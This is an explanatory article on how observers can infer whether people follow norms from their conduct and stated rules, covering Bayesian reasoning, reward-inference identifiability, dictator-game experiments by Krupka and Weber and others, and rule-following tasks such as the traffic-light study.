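# Using what people say the rules are to interpret what they do

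## Why conduct alone does not show whether someone follows a norm

A norm is a rule or standard about how people ought to behave. Newcomers to a group learn its norms by watching what members do and listening to what members say one should do. Economists, psychologists and engineers who study norms use the same two kinds of evidence, and both have a weakness. Someone whose conduct fits a rule may respect the rule or may simply be acting in their own interest. Stating a rule takes little effort, and the speaker may gain something from it. Whether words and conduct together reveal more than conduct alone depends on who is speaking and what they stand to gain.

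Suppose a customer in a shop pays too much and turns to leave without noticing. The clerk calls the customer back and returns the extra money in view of a security camera. A norm-follower would do this because it is right, while a self-interested clerk would do it because the manager checks the recordings and would fire a thief. If both kinds of clerk would return the money on camera with probability 0.95, allowing for distraction and haste, then someone who sees the clerk return it learns nothing about which kind of clerk it is.

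### Kinds of norm

"Norm" has several meanings, and a clerk can follow a norm in one sense while breaking a norm in another. A *stated norm* is a rule that someone says people should follow, such as "always give back the excess". An *enacted norm* is the rule that people's conduct fits, whatever they say. If all the clerks on a street state the rule about excess change but most pocket the money when nobody is looking, the enacted norm on that street is closer to "give it back if you might get caught".

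A *social norm* is a group's shared view of which acts are appropriate. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, place it in second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe, such as the clerk's beliefs about what colleagues and customers would approve of. A *personal norm* is what an individual thinks is right, whatever the group thinks. The two can differ across a whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports a survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

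A *descriptive norm* is what members of a group commonly do. Because "norm" can also mean what they approve of, economists often call that an *injunctive norm*, as Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) do in *Experimental methods*, their review of ways to measure norms.

The frequency of a behavior is a poor guide to whether a social norm governs it. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count the habit as a social norm. Conversely, a norm can govern behavior that is rare. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik people who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. An observer would have seen little sharing and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though that norm was why they hunted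 alone.

### Working backwards from acts to wants

Economists and computer scientists have a formal version of the clerk problem. A *reward function* describes what an agent wants by giving each situation or act a numerical score. *Reward inference* means working out that function from the agent's behaviour or from other evidence. When the evidence is behaviour, it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with a reward function and learns how to act.

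*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives some typical uses. A labour economist watches workers choose between job offers to learn what they value in a job. A health economist studies physicians' treatment decisions to learn how they trade risk against benefit. An engineer records expert drivers to find a reward function that would lead an automated car to drive as they do. The records contain situations, acts and what happened next, but never the reward.

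The inference rests on an assumption that people lean towards acts with a higher long-run value, where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[V(s′)]

In this formula, s is the situation, a is the act, Q is the act's long-run value, and r is its immediate reward. V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows, E is an average over what might happen, and β is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent discounts future value. In the standard model, the probability of an act grows exponentially with Q, so an observer can infer the difference in Q between two acts by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a clerk returns the money 95 times in 100, the ratio is 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.94, so returning the money is worth about 2.94 units more to this clerk than keeping it.

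Conduct alone does not show where the 2.94 comes from. Suppose β is 0.9. One clerk might get 2.94 from handing the money back and nothing afterwards. Another might get nothing from the act itself and 3.27 a moment later from the customer's thanks, which is worth 2.94 after discounting. Both return the money 95 times in 100, so the observer could not tell them apart by making more recordings. This is *non-identifiability*: two or more explanations fit all the available data equally well, so more of the same data cannot separate them.

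The pair of clerks is an instance of a general result. Give every situation an arbitrary credit Φ(s), and replace the reward function r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)]

Each act loses the discounted credit of the situation it leads to, but the agent collects that credit on arrival, so no comparison between acts changes. In the clerk's case, the credit is 3.27 for the situation in which the customer has the money back. As Kang recounts, the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that in this model two reward functions produce the same conduct exactly when they differ by such a credit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit on what conduct can show to much more general sets of situations and acts, so it is not confined to small textbook examples.

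Observed conduct leaves a person's rewards partly undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that an observer must find n × k rewards for an agent who faces n situations with k possible acts in each, while the observed frequencies supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. For a clerk who faces ten situations with two possible acts in each, the observer has ten known frequencies and twenty unknown rewards.

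Even more reward functions fit the conduct of a clerk who never slips. If the clerk returned the money 100 times out of 100, any reward for returning it would fit, as long as it exceeded the reward for keeping it. A reward function that scored every act the same would also fit, since any conduct would then count as best. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and proposed choosing the reward function that most separates the observed conduct from the alternatives. That rule gives no further reason to think the chosen function is the true one.

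Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward function. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ambiguities are harmless for each use. An observer who only wants to reproduce the clerk's conduct in the same shop can use any reward function that fits that conduct, but predicting what the clerk will do after the camera breaks requires the right one. Cao and colleagues have this second use in mind when they say that a reward function should predict conduct in changed settings.

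They also show that an observer who sees the same agent, with the same rewards, in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to an added constant. Suppose the customer has already left when the clerk finds the excess, so the clerk would have to post it back and would get no thanks. The clerk who values the act of returning the money still does it, but the one who values the thanks no longer has a reason to.

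Econometricians often instead fix the reward of one act in advance. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the cost of a new engine is specified in the model, and the other rewards follow from it. As Kang summarizes it, more precise answers need some structure that the conduct does not supply. A different kind of evidence from the behaviour itself, added to narrow the possible explanations, is called *side information*, and a stated norm could serve as this evidence.

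All of this assumes that the observer knows how people's desires lead to their actions. Without that assumption, the observer cannot even tell from conduct alone what people value and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. This difficulty motivated the researcher Stuart Armstrong's proposal to treat people's answers as evidence of their values.

### When rule and interest recommend the same act

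The camera creates a simpler kind of non-identifiability, one that needs no theory of discounting. The norm and the clerk's interest both recommend returning the money, so the act is equally likely from either motive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. If p is the probability, before the evidence, that the clerk is a norm-follower, then afterwards it is

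p · P(evidence | norm-follower) / [p · P(evidence | norm-follower) + (1 − p) · P(evidence | self-interested)]

With p at 0.5 and both likelihoods at 0.95, the probability that the clerk follows the norm is still 0.5 after the return. Odds, the probability of one explanation divided by that of the other, are often easier to work with. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence from a norm-follower divided by its probability from a self-interested clerk. For the return on camera the ratio is 1, so even a thousand such returns leave the odds unchanged.

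Görges and Nosenzo make the same argument about women's employment, where policymakers often blame gender norms for the gap between women's and men's working hours. In their model, a woman chooses her hours of paid work by weighing the goods her wages buy, her time at home with her child, and the disapproval she meets if she works more than a gender norm allows. Short hours can result from a strict norm, low wages (perhaps because employers discriminate), or a strong preference for time at home, and employment figures alone are consistent with all three.

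Germany is a real example of this difficulty. Shortly before reunification, over 90 percent of East German women took part in the labour force, nearly the same share as East German men. In West Germany, women's participation was at most 60 percent, almost 25 percentage points below men's. The gap between men's and women's employment still differs between East and West more than thirty years later, and people often cite this as proof that socialism left more egalitarian norms behind. But the East also kept a denser network of daycare, and its employers, after decades of experience with mothers as workers, may discriminate less against them. A government choosing between more nurseries and a hiring quota would want to know which explanation holds. Görges and Nosenzo conclude that researchers have to measure the norm itself, by asking people what others approve of. They add that measuring a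 norm does not show that it causes the behaviour. To show that, researchers would have to see the norm change for some outside reason and working hours change with it.

Some methods for learning norms from conduct assume that the other motive is absent. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built artificial agents that use Bayes' rule to work out a group's norms from what its members do. Each agent assumes that the others know the norms and plan their acts to comply with them. This assumption makes the learning much easier, and it is sensible when the question is *which* norms a group has. It cannot help with the clerk, because the observer wants to find out whether the clerk acts on the norm.

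### What a statement adds

Now suppose the clerk says that one should always return excess change. If norm-followers say this with probability 0.9 and self-interested clerks with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability of norm-following rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If self-interested clerks also say it with probability 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. The same remark leads to different conclusions because the observer is using a different *speaker model*, an assumption about how a person's aims and beliefs affect what they say.

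Praising a norm can even be evidence that the speaker does not follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people who give blood or return lost wallets often play down their good deeds and offer selfish reasons for them. Because of similar modesty, clerks who follow a norm of honesty might praise honesty with probability only 0.6, while self-interested clerks might praise it with probability 0.9 to please the manager. Hearing a clerk praise honesty would then lower the probability that the clerk follows the norm from 0.5 to 0.4.

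There is also no general reason to expect people to misreport. According to the review by Charness and colleagues, misreporting is a threat when people know they can gain something from it, such as money, a better image or safety from retaliation. One pre-registered test they cite found only a small and statistically non-significant tendency to give the socially desirable answer.

Conduct becomes informative once the camera is off. Suppose a norm-follower returns the money unwatched with probability 0.9 and a self-interested clerk does so with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, which alone would raise the probability that the clerk follows the norm from 0.5 to about 0.82. Together with the informative statement, it gives odds of 13.5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.93. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among clerks of the same kind, those who state the rule are as likely to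 return the money as those who keep quiet.

| Evidence | Probability from a norm-follower | Probability from a self-interested clerk | Norm-following, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the money on camera | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| States the rule; self-interested clerks seldom do | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| States the rule; both kinds usually do | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Returns the money unwatched | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
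| Makes the informative statement, then returns the money unwatched | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Makes the informative statement, then keeps the money unwatched | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

### Finding out how much the words are worth

The numbers 0.9 and 0.3 are invented, and a real observer would need a way to estimate them. Watching clerks on camera would not provide one. Among 100 clerks, half of each kind, 95 percent of those who state the rule return the money on camera, and so do 95 percent of those who do not. These rates are the same whether or not the statement is informative.

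The two possibilities lead to different results when the camera is off. If self-interested clerks state the rule with probability 0.3, about 73 percent of the clerks who state it return the money, compared with 29 percent of those who keep quiet. If self-interested clerks state it as often as norm-followers do, 55 percent of each group return the money. So an observer can learn how informative the statement is only when the rule and self-interest call for different actions. Until then, the best course is to average over the possibilities. An observer who thinks 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely for self-interested clerks should use 0.6, and the statement then raises the probability that a clerk follows the norm only from 0.5 to 0.6.

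Researchers who design artificial worlds can make a rule conflict with self-interest. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer, controlled by a language model, in a simulated café or shop whose community has a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as a rule about which door to leave by. Anyone can break the norm, but doing so draws a public sanction. At least one other inhabitant breaks it while the newcomer is learning, so the newcomer has a chance to see a violation and its sanction. In the tests that follow, the shortest route to the newcomer's goal always violates the norm, and a newcomer who takes it fails. The strongest of the seven language models reached its goals without a violation in 55.3 percent of tests. The models sometimes changed course after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from watching others comply or incur sanctions. The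 design sets the norm against the newcomer's interest in taking the shortest route, but not against all self-interest. Each sanction also lowers the newcomer's reward, so a newcomer who has understood the norm has a selfish reason to obey it.

Lost wallets are a case outside the laboratory similar to the unwatched till. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?* (Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, 2025) used data on 17,303 wallets that experimenters had handed to front-desk workers at banks, hotels, post offices and other institutions in 40 countries. The experimenter claimed to have found the wallet outside, asked for no receipt and left. The worker could keep it at little risk and presumably did not know that anyone was recording the outcome. The paper compared each country's rate of reported wallets with its residents' answers to well-known surveys. Answers to some questions,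 including the World Values Survey's question on whether most people can be trusted, tracked the reporting rates closely. Answers to a similar question about trust from the Global Preferences Survey did not. An observer could hardly have told from the wording alone which question would track the rates.

These questions are about trust, which is not the same as a stated norm. A survey in the United Kingdom, Poland and the United States comes closer to measuring one. In it, 89 percent of respondents rated keeping a lost wallet as somewhat or very inappropriate. Because nearly everyone gives this answer, it does little to distinguish people who follow the norm from people who don't. If half the population followed the norm and all of them gave this answer, hearing it from a stranger would raise the probability that the stranger follows the norm from 0.5 to only 0.56. The rare answer that keeping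 the wallet is acceptable is far more informative about the person who gives it.

The wallet study also compares countries. Even in a country where many people profess trust and many wallets are returned, many individuals may do only one of the two. In older studies of individuals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's beliefs about honesty were often uncorrelated with how honestly they behaved. To replace the clerk's 0.9 and 0.3 with measured values, a researcher needs to record both what people say and what they do when unwatched, using the same people or at least people in the same situation.

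## Sharing money in dictator games, with norms rated by people who are not playing

The *dictator game* is the closest thing economists have to the clerk's unwatched till. An experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum such as $10, and the dictator decides how much to pass to another person, who has no say. Dictators who cared only about money would keep everything, but most share something. On average, dictators give away 20 to 25 percent.

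A dictator who gives money away is not purely greedy, but may be obeying a norm of fair division, may like the other person to have some money, or may want to look generous. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, tried to isolate the influence of the norm. They measured the norm by asking people who were not playing, then tested whether dictators chose differently when the norm changed but the money at stake did not.

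### Paying raters to agree

Krupka and Weber recruited 199 raters in Pittsburgh and Michigan. Each rater read a description of a dictator game and judged all eleven ways of dividing $10 in whole dollars, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The scale had no neutral midpoint, since raters might have picked one only because it stood out. At the end of a session, the experimenters drew one division at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to every rater whose rating of it matched the most common rating.

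The payment gives these speakers a known motive. They earn nothing by stating an unusual private opinion or by sounding virtuous, and do best by predicting what the others will answer. To do that they need a standard that everyone knows and expects everyone else to use, and a social norm is such a standard. The raters also had no stake in the norm itself, since their pay did not depend on how any dictator divided the money. (Other economists have since questioned raters who did have a stake.)

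Krupka and Weber turned the four answers into scores of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. The average score of an act a is its rating, N(a).

### Giving and taking

Each rater judged one of two versions of the game. In the "standard" version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing, and the dictator can give. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions. A dictator who wants to end up with $8 gives $2 in the standard game and takes $3 in the bully game.

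No rater saw both versions before judging one of them; 107 judged the standard game and 92 the bully game. These are their average ratings of the divisions that leave the dictator with at least half:

| Dictator / other person | Act in the standard game | Rating | Act in the bully game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9 / $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
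| $8 / $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7 / $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6 / $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Leave things alone | 0.93 |

Raters in both versions thought the equal split very appropriate and keeping everything very inappropriate. Their ratings differed most for the choices in between, where they rated taking money about 0.2 lower than giving too little. Krupka and Weber drew two predictions from this. More dictators should split equally in the bully game, because every more profitable act looks worse there. And among the dictators who keep more than half, a larger share should keep everything, because a small concession to the other person no longer makes the choice look much more appropriate.

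A different group of students then played for real money after lectures at Carnegie Mellon University, with 52 as dictators in the standard game and 54 in the bully game. Each dictator went alone into a hallway with two envelopes, moved dollar bills between them, and dropped the other person's envelope through a slot in a sealed box. Neither the recipient nor the experimenters could tell who had given what.

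Nine dictators gave away more than half. Among the rest, 8 of 48 (17 percent) split the money equally in the standard game and 18 of 49 (37 percent) did so in the bully game. Of those who kept more than half, 16 of 40 kept everything in the standard game and 16 of 31 did so in the bully game. Both differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction.

### From ratings to a norm weight

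To measure how much the norm mattered, Krupka and Weber assumed that a dictator values an act by the money it brings and by how appropriate people think it is:

u(a) = V(money) + γN(a)

Here u(a) is the utility of the act, V is the value of the money the dictator ends up with, and γ is the *norm weight*, which shows how much the dictator will give up to act appropriately. A dictator with a γ of zero always keeps everything. For the estimates they took V to be a fixed amount b per dollar. As in the model used for reward inference, the probability of an act grows exponentially with its utility, so the odds of choosing one act over another are

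exp(b × difference in money + γ × difference in rating)

Besides their own data, Krupka and Weber used dictators' choices from two earlier sets of experiments, whose games their raters had also judged. Across all 359 dictators, the best-fitting values were b = 0.750 per dollar and γ = 1.856 per unit of rating.

Compared with keeping $8, the equal split costs the dictator $3, which lowers utility by 3 × 0.750 = 2.25 in either game. In the standard game, the equal split's rating is higher by 0.87 + 0.44 = 1.31, which raises utility by 1.31 × 1.856 = 2.43. The norm slightly outweighs the money, so the odds of choosing the equal split over keeping $8 are exp(0.18), or about 1.2 to 1. In the bully game, the difference in rating is 0.93 + 0.67 = 1.60, which raises utility by 2.97, and the odds rise to exp(0.72), or about 2.1 to 1.

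The same arithmetic, applied to all the divisions in the table, predicts that about 16 percent of dictators will split equally in the standard game and 23 percent in the bully game. The actual shares were 17 and 37 percent. The model is almost exactly right about the standard game and predicts the direction of the change, but only about a third of its size. With some fifty dictators in each game, that shortfall could be due to chance.

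### Why the comparison says something about norms

The clerk on camera was uninformative because the same act followed the norm and served the clerk's interest. In the dictator game the norm and self-interest conflict, but someone who gives money away may be respecting the norm or acting out of kindness. Comparing the standard game with the bully game helps separate these motives, because the money is the same in both and its effect on the odds cancels. The log odds then change by γ times the change in the difference between the ratings. For the equal split against $8, that difference grows by 0.29 from the standard game to the bully game, and exp(0.29 × 1.856) is about 1.7, the factor by which the odds rise from 1.2 to 2.1.

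Kindness also cannot explain why the share of equal splits doubled, if kindness means caring how much the other person ends up with. A dictator who likes equal incomes has just as much reason to split equally in one game as in the other.

The raters were also not the dictators, which matters because people who have just kept $8 might call that appropriate to excuse themselves. Their ratings would then match their behavior even if they had not been following a norm. Krupka and Weber's raters had no such behavior to excuse, and the dictators knew nothing about the ratings.

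The games could still differ in something other than the norm. A dictator who does nothing ends up with an equal split in the bully game and with all $10 in the standard game, so inertia alone would produce more equal splits in the bully game. But inertia would also mean that fewer dictators ended up with everything in the bully game, and 16 of 54 did, nearly the same proportion as the 16 of 52 in the standard game.

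The estimate itself has a weakness that is harder to dismiss. The figure of 1.856 reflects both the change in behavior between the two games and which acts dictators preferred within each game. Within each game, the equal split is both the highest-rated act and the one with the most equal outcome. Dictators who cared about equality and not at all about norms would often choose it, and the calculation would attribute their choices to γ. The change between the games is good evidence that norms matter, but the size of γ may partly reflect other motives.

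### What "about $5" means

Dividing the weight on the norm by the weight on money gives the value of the norm in dollars. Moving from a rating of −1 to a rating of 1 is worth 2 × 1.856 / 0.750, or $4.95, and Krupka and Weber conclude that people will give up roughly $5 to act appropriately instead of inappropriately. No two acts in either game are rated that far apart. In the standard game, splitting equally is rated 1.67 higher than keeping everything. That difference is worth $4.13, but splitting equally costs the dictator $5, so the model predicts that more dictators will keep everything than split equally.

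The sum was nearly the same in two of the three data sets, at $5.66 in Krupka and Weber's own experiment and $5.68 in one by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber. In the second experiment, dictators could leave with $10, and the other person would never learn about the game. Most dictators left, and sharing fell by about half. This behaviour fits the ratings, which averaged −0.07 for leaving quietly and −0.80 for playing and keeping all $10, although both acts have the same financial result.

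The third set of data came from the economist John List, who gave dictators $5 and let some of them also take $1 from the other person. That option made keeping the $5 more acceptable, raising its rating from −0.75 to −0.26, and far fewer dictators split equally. The norm was worth only $2.67 to these dictators. Since the stake was also half as large, dictators may be willing to give up a share of the stake, somewhat over half, rather than a fixed sum. The difference between the experiments was not statistically significant, but Krupka and Weber found that weights from the $10 games predicted more fairness in the $5 game than there was, and they expect much larger stakes to require different weights.

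### Do the ratings measure a norm?

Paying raters to agree does not ensure that they report a norm, since they could agree on something else, such as what most people would do. In the standard game, the raters were not describing common behavior, because 83 percent of them called the equal split very appropriate, while only 8 of the 52 dictators chose it. In related work that Krupka and Weber cite, foreign-born students in the United States gave different ratings when they had to match American students than when they had to match people from their home country, as one would expect if they were reporting the norm of a particular group.

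The instructions, however, ask raters what they themselves believe is appropriate, then pay them for giving the most common answer. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, varied this wording with 1,228 online participants. Some saw a reminder of the payment at every question, and others saw none. Some were instead asked directly what most people would answer, which removed the mismatch, and some were not paid for matching. The ratings hardly changed, even though only about half of the participants in his first experiment could say afterwards what their task had been. As he points out, such tests are easy to pass when people's own opinions and the norm largely agree, as they do about sharing $10.

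His ratings varied unusually little, from −0.10 to 0.56, perhaps because he showed the acts one at a time and in random order. Dictators' choices depend on γ multiplied by the ratings, so if the same norm produces ratings only 40 percent as far apart, γ must be 2.5 times as large to explain the same choices. The $5 price of acting appropriately would then rise to about $12, more than the whole sum to be divided. The norm weight γ is therefore comparable only between studies that collect ratings in the same way.

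Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the comparison of giving and taking with 751 people from a representative American sample. With the original method, ratings of the acts that leave the dictator with more than half were 0.22 lower in the bully game, close to the original average of 0.19. When they asked people how socially appropriate each act was, without paying them to match other people's answers, the gap was 0.43. The unpaid answers also fitted the choices of the original 106 dictators slightly better than the paid ones.

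About half of the people who had to match others misunderstood the task at first, compared with fewer than a tenth of those who gave plain answers. Huffman and colleagues suspect that guessing what others will guess makes raters cautious, so they fall back on comparing the dollar amounts. If so, the original method understates how much norms differ between situations. The researchers still advise against relying on plain answers where a norm is controversial, because nothing then discourages people from giving the answer that makes them look good.

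### Social norms, personal norms and image

A dictator who refuses to take money may be respecting what others think or following a personal conviction that taking is wrong. Krupka and Weber's γ cannot separate the two, because taking probably goes against both the raters' shared view and the dictators' private convictions. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, therefore measured both in the same people. In an online survey, 250 participants rated the acts in four games twice, once according to society's opinion, with a payment for matching others' ratings, and once according to their own opinion, without a payment. They did not know then that they would later play the games themselves, which they did in a laboratory about four weeks later.

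Participants' own ratings of an act correlated with their ratings of society's view of it, at 0.72 in the dictator game, but the two differed in half of the cases. When participants played the dictator game in private, the weights were 0.727 per euro, 0.734 per unit of social norm and 1.399 per unit of personal norm. Moving from one end of the rating scale to the other was therefore worth about €2.00 for the social norm and €3.85 for the personal norm. Together these come to nearly €5.90, close to the $5.66 that Krupka and Weber found with a single norm in their experiment. The currencies and methods differ, but the similarity suggests that much of what looks like respect for a social norm may be personal conviction.

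Bašić and Verrina also tested the effect of concern for image by telling about half of the participants beforehand that everyone would have to stand up at the end, say their first name and read out their choices. In the dictator game, the weight on the social norm rose from 0.80 to 2.06, while the weight on the personal norm barely moved. The social weight also rose in a version where a tax reduced the gift, but it did not rise significantly in two games about rejecting or punishing unfair offers. Bašić and Verrina acknowledge that γ in their model includes whatever a person gains or loses in the eyes of others. An observer who estimates γ from public behavior will therefore overstate how much people respect the norm in private.

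Krupka and Weber's sealed box largely removed this concern in their own experiment, but not in the earlier ones they reanalysed. Participants whose choices are hidden from one another might still want to impress the researchers. In a 2023 revision, Bašić and Verrina addressed this with a treatment in which even the experimenters could not link choices to people. Personal norms predicted choices about as well as before.

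The unpaid personal ratings have their own problem, because people who intend to keep the money may persuade themselves that keeping it is right. Money and social norms both helped predict people's choices even after accounting for these ratings, so the ratings were not just statements of what people wanted to do. Self-interest could still have partly shifted their convictions.

### Caring about the other person

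Carpenter and Robbett (2022), in *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, examined whether the weight people seem to place on norms partly reflects kindness. They had 399 people make 45 choices between two divisions of money, while another 199 people rated the options using Krupka and Weber's method. In some choices the dictator got more than the other person under either option, and in others less. The raters strongly favoured helping someone worse off, but thought it slightly more appropriate not to sacrifice money for someone better off. A dictator who gives up money to help someone better off is therefore unlikely to be following the norm, and on average the dictators did put some weight on the payoff of a person who was better off.

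Without norms in the model, the average dictator appeared willing to give up $0.52 to raise a poorer person's payoff by $1. With norms included, this fell to $0.32, so more than a third of the apparent kindness was attention to what is appropriate. Kindness can also be mistaken for concern about norms. With concern for the other person in the model, moving from very inappropriate to very appropriate was worth only $0.80 to $1. Krupka and Weber's estimate of $5 probably includes some kindness, though their games and stakes were different.

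Carpenter and Robbett then sorted the dictators into types by how they chose. Slightly over half were strong altruists, whose choices showed no clear influence of norms. About 42 percent were norm-followers, who showed no additional concern for a poorer person once the model accounted for the norm. The few others disliked having less than the other person. The sorting was not entirely stable across versions of the game. In another version, a computer might cut the dictators off at a random moment and impose the selfish option, so they could blame a selfish result on the interruption. Norms influenced the strong altruists in that version too.

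### From the group's norm to one person's motive

Krupka and Weber's N(a) is an average over raters and their γ is an average over dictators, so neither describes a particular person. Each dictator played only one version of the game, so Krupka and Weber could not observe whether an individual's choice changed when the norm did.

Suppose a dictator in the bully game splits the money equally. In that game 37 percent of dictators did so, compared with 17 percent in the standard game. If everyone who would split equally in the standard game would also do so in the bully game, there is about a 54 percent chance (20 in 37) that this dictator split equally because taking seemed worse than not giving. Otherwise, the dictator would have split equally in either game, out of kindness, conviction or respect for the norm, and the comparison doesn't show which.

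An average rating can also hide disagreement about what the norm is. Giving away all $10 in the standard game has a mildly positive average rating of 0.18, but 43 percent of raters called it very appropriate and 26 percent called it very inappropriate. In *Social norms with private values*, D'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2020) found that people's giving in a variant of the dictator game varied more when their expectations about what others approve of were more dispersed. Two dictators who give different amounts may care equally about acting appropriately but disagree about what is appropriate.

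Bašić and Verrina's design comes closer to measuring individuals because it pairs each person's conduct with that person's own ratings, but the weights they report are averages over everyone who played. Finding out how much one person cares about norms requires a separate measure of that person. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov introduced one such measure, a rule-following task, in *Norms Make Preferences Social* and compared the results with the same people's play in dictator and other games.

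## Waiting at a red light on a screen, where the stated rule has no purpose

In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's rule-following task, a participant walks a stick figure across a screen past five red traffic lights. The participant loses money every second and can walk on at any time, but has read that the rule is to wait for green. Unlike sharing money, waiting at the lights helps nobody, but 62.5 percent of participants in their university laboratory followed the rule.

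Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, simplified the task and ran it on a much larger scale, with 14,034 participants, most of them Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In the dictator game research, Krupka and Weber's raters put into words a norm that already existed, whereas these researchers made up a rule, stated it, and recorded who obeyed.

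### What the wait costs

The participant moves a circle across the screen, past a single red light and over a finish line. One click sends the circle to the light, where it stops, and a second click sends it on. The participant starts with 20 points, worth $1, and loses a point every second until the circle crosses the line. The light turns green after 12 seconds, but participants don't know this beforehand. The instructions explain that faster participants earn more. They also include the sentence "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green", which a pop-up message repeats just before the start. Participants who go straight through typically earn about 85 cents, and those who wait earn about 35 cents.

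This setup removes the usual reasons for obeying a rule. Participants face no penalty for breaking it, and they have no reputation to protect because they act alone and the experimenters cannot identify them. Their choice affects nobody else, except that the experimenters save 50 cents if they obey. Unlike a self-interested clerk on camera, a participant who understood this task and cared only about money would break the rule. Waiting is therefore strong evidence that a participant has some other motive, but it does not show which one.

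Gächter and colleagues sort the possible motives with a framework they call CRISP. Conformity with a rule (C) depends on intrinsic respect for rules (R), extrinsic incentives (I), social expectations (S) and social preferences (P), meaning concern for what happens to others. Social expectations are beliefs about what other people do and approve of, and they can influence someone who is alone. In the basic task, incentives favour breaking the rule and nobody else is affected, so only respect for rules and social expectations remain as reasons to wait. The researchers use the framework as a checklist of motives to add or remove from one experiment to the next, not to predict how many people will obey.

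### How many people waited

Of the 4,970 participants who went straight from the instructions to the task, 70.0 percent waited for green. Another 2,762 first had to work out what they would earn by waiting and by going early, and 57.8 percent of them waited.

People are used to stopping at red lights, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had found that some participants waited even when the instructions mentioned no rule, though fewer than when the instructions included one. The stated rule therefore cannot explain every wait. To remove the effect of habit, Gächter and colleagues replaced the light with a grey area where participants were told to wait until a cross disappeared. Of 1,251 people who did this version after answering the questions about earnings, 59.7 percent waited, so habit is not the main explanation.

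Other groups gave similar results. The rate was 60.2 percent among students in a Nottingham laboratory, 52.7 percent among 10- to 20-year-olds in Berlin, and 55 percent among Swedes who did the abstract version. In another task, the rule is to put balls into a blue bucket although a yellow one pays more. Conformity averaged 56 percent across five countries.

The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports a 2021 attempt with a very different result, in which only 25 percent of 381 Mechanical Turk participants followed the rule. The researchers discount this result because 60 percent of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40 percent said they had done a similar task before. But even among those new to the task, only 32 percent followed the rule. Only 40 people who did the traffic-light version were new to it and had no suspicious address, too few to draw a firm conclusion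 from. Later studies on a better-vetted website found rates close to the original ones, which supports the researchers' explanation.

Researchers can also use these tasks to compare individuals. When adolescents in Colombia and Northern Ireland did the bucket task twice, weeks apart, individuals tended to behave the same way both times. But the traffic-light task partly measures patience. In the supplement's analysis, each additional point on a 0-to-10 patience scale was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of waiting. People who said they would cooperate with a partner only if the partner cooperated were just 2.5 percentage points more likely to wait than others. The bucket task requires no patience, so it is better for comparing individuals.

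### What people expect of one another

Gächter and colleagues tested whether the made-up rule created social expectations by asking 99 people who had not done the task to rate how appropriate it was to wait and to go early. They used Krupka and Weber's method, which pays raters for matching each other's answers. Nearly 80 percent rated waiting as very appropriate, and 90 percent rated going early as somewhat or very inappropriate. Another 95 people guessed what percentage of participants had waited, and their median guess of 60 percent was almost exactly right. Stating a pointless rule was enough to make people think that others would approve of following it and that most would follow it.

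The researchers then tested how much such beliefs matter. They asked new participants to choose between waiting and earning 35 cents or going early and earning 85 cents in each of five scenarios. For some participants, the scenarios differed in how many other people disapproved of breaking the rule, and for the rest, in how many other people followed it. One scenario matched the results of an earlier study and determined the participant's pay, so any of the five choices could affect what they earned.

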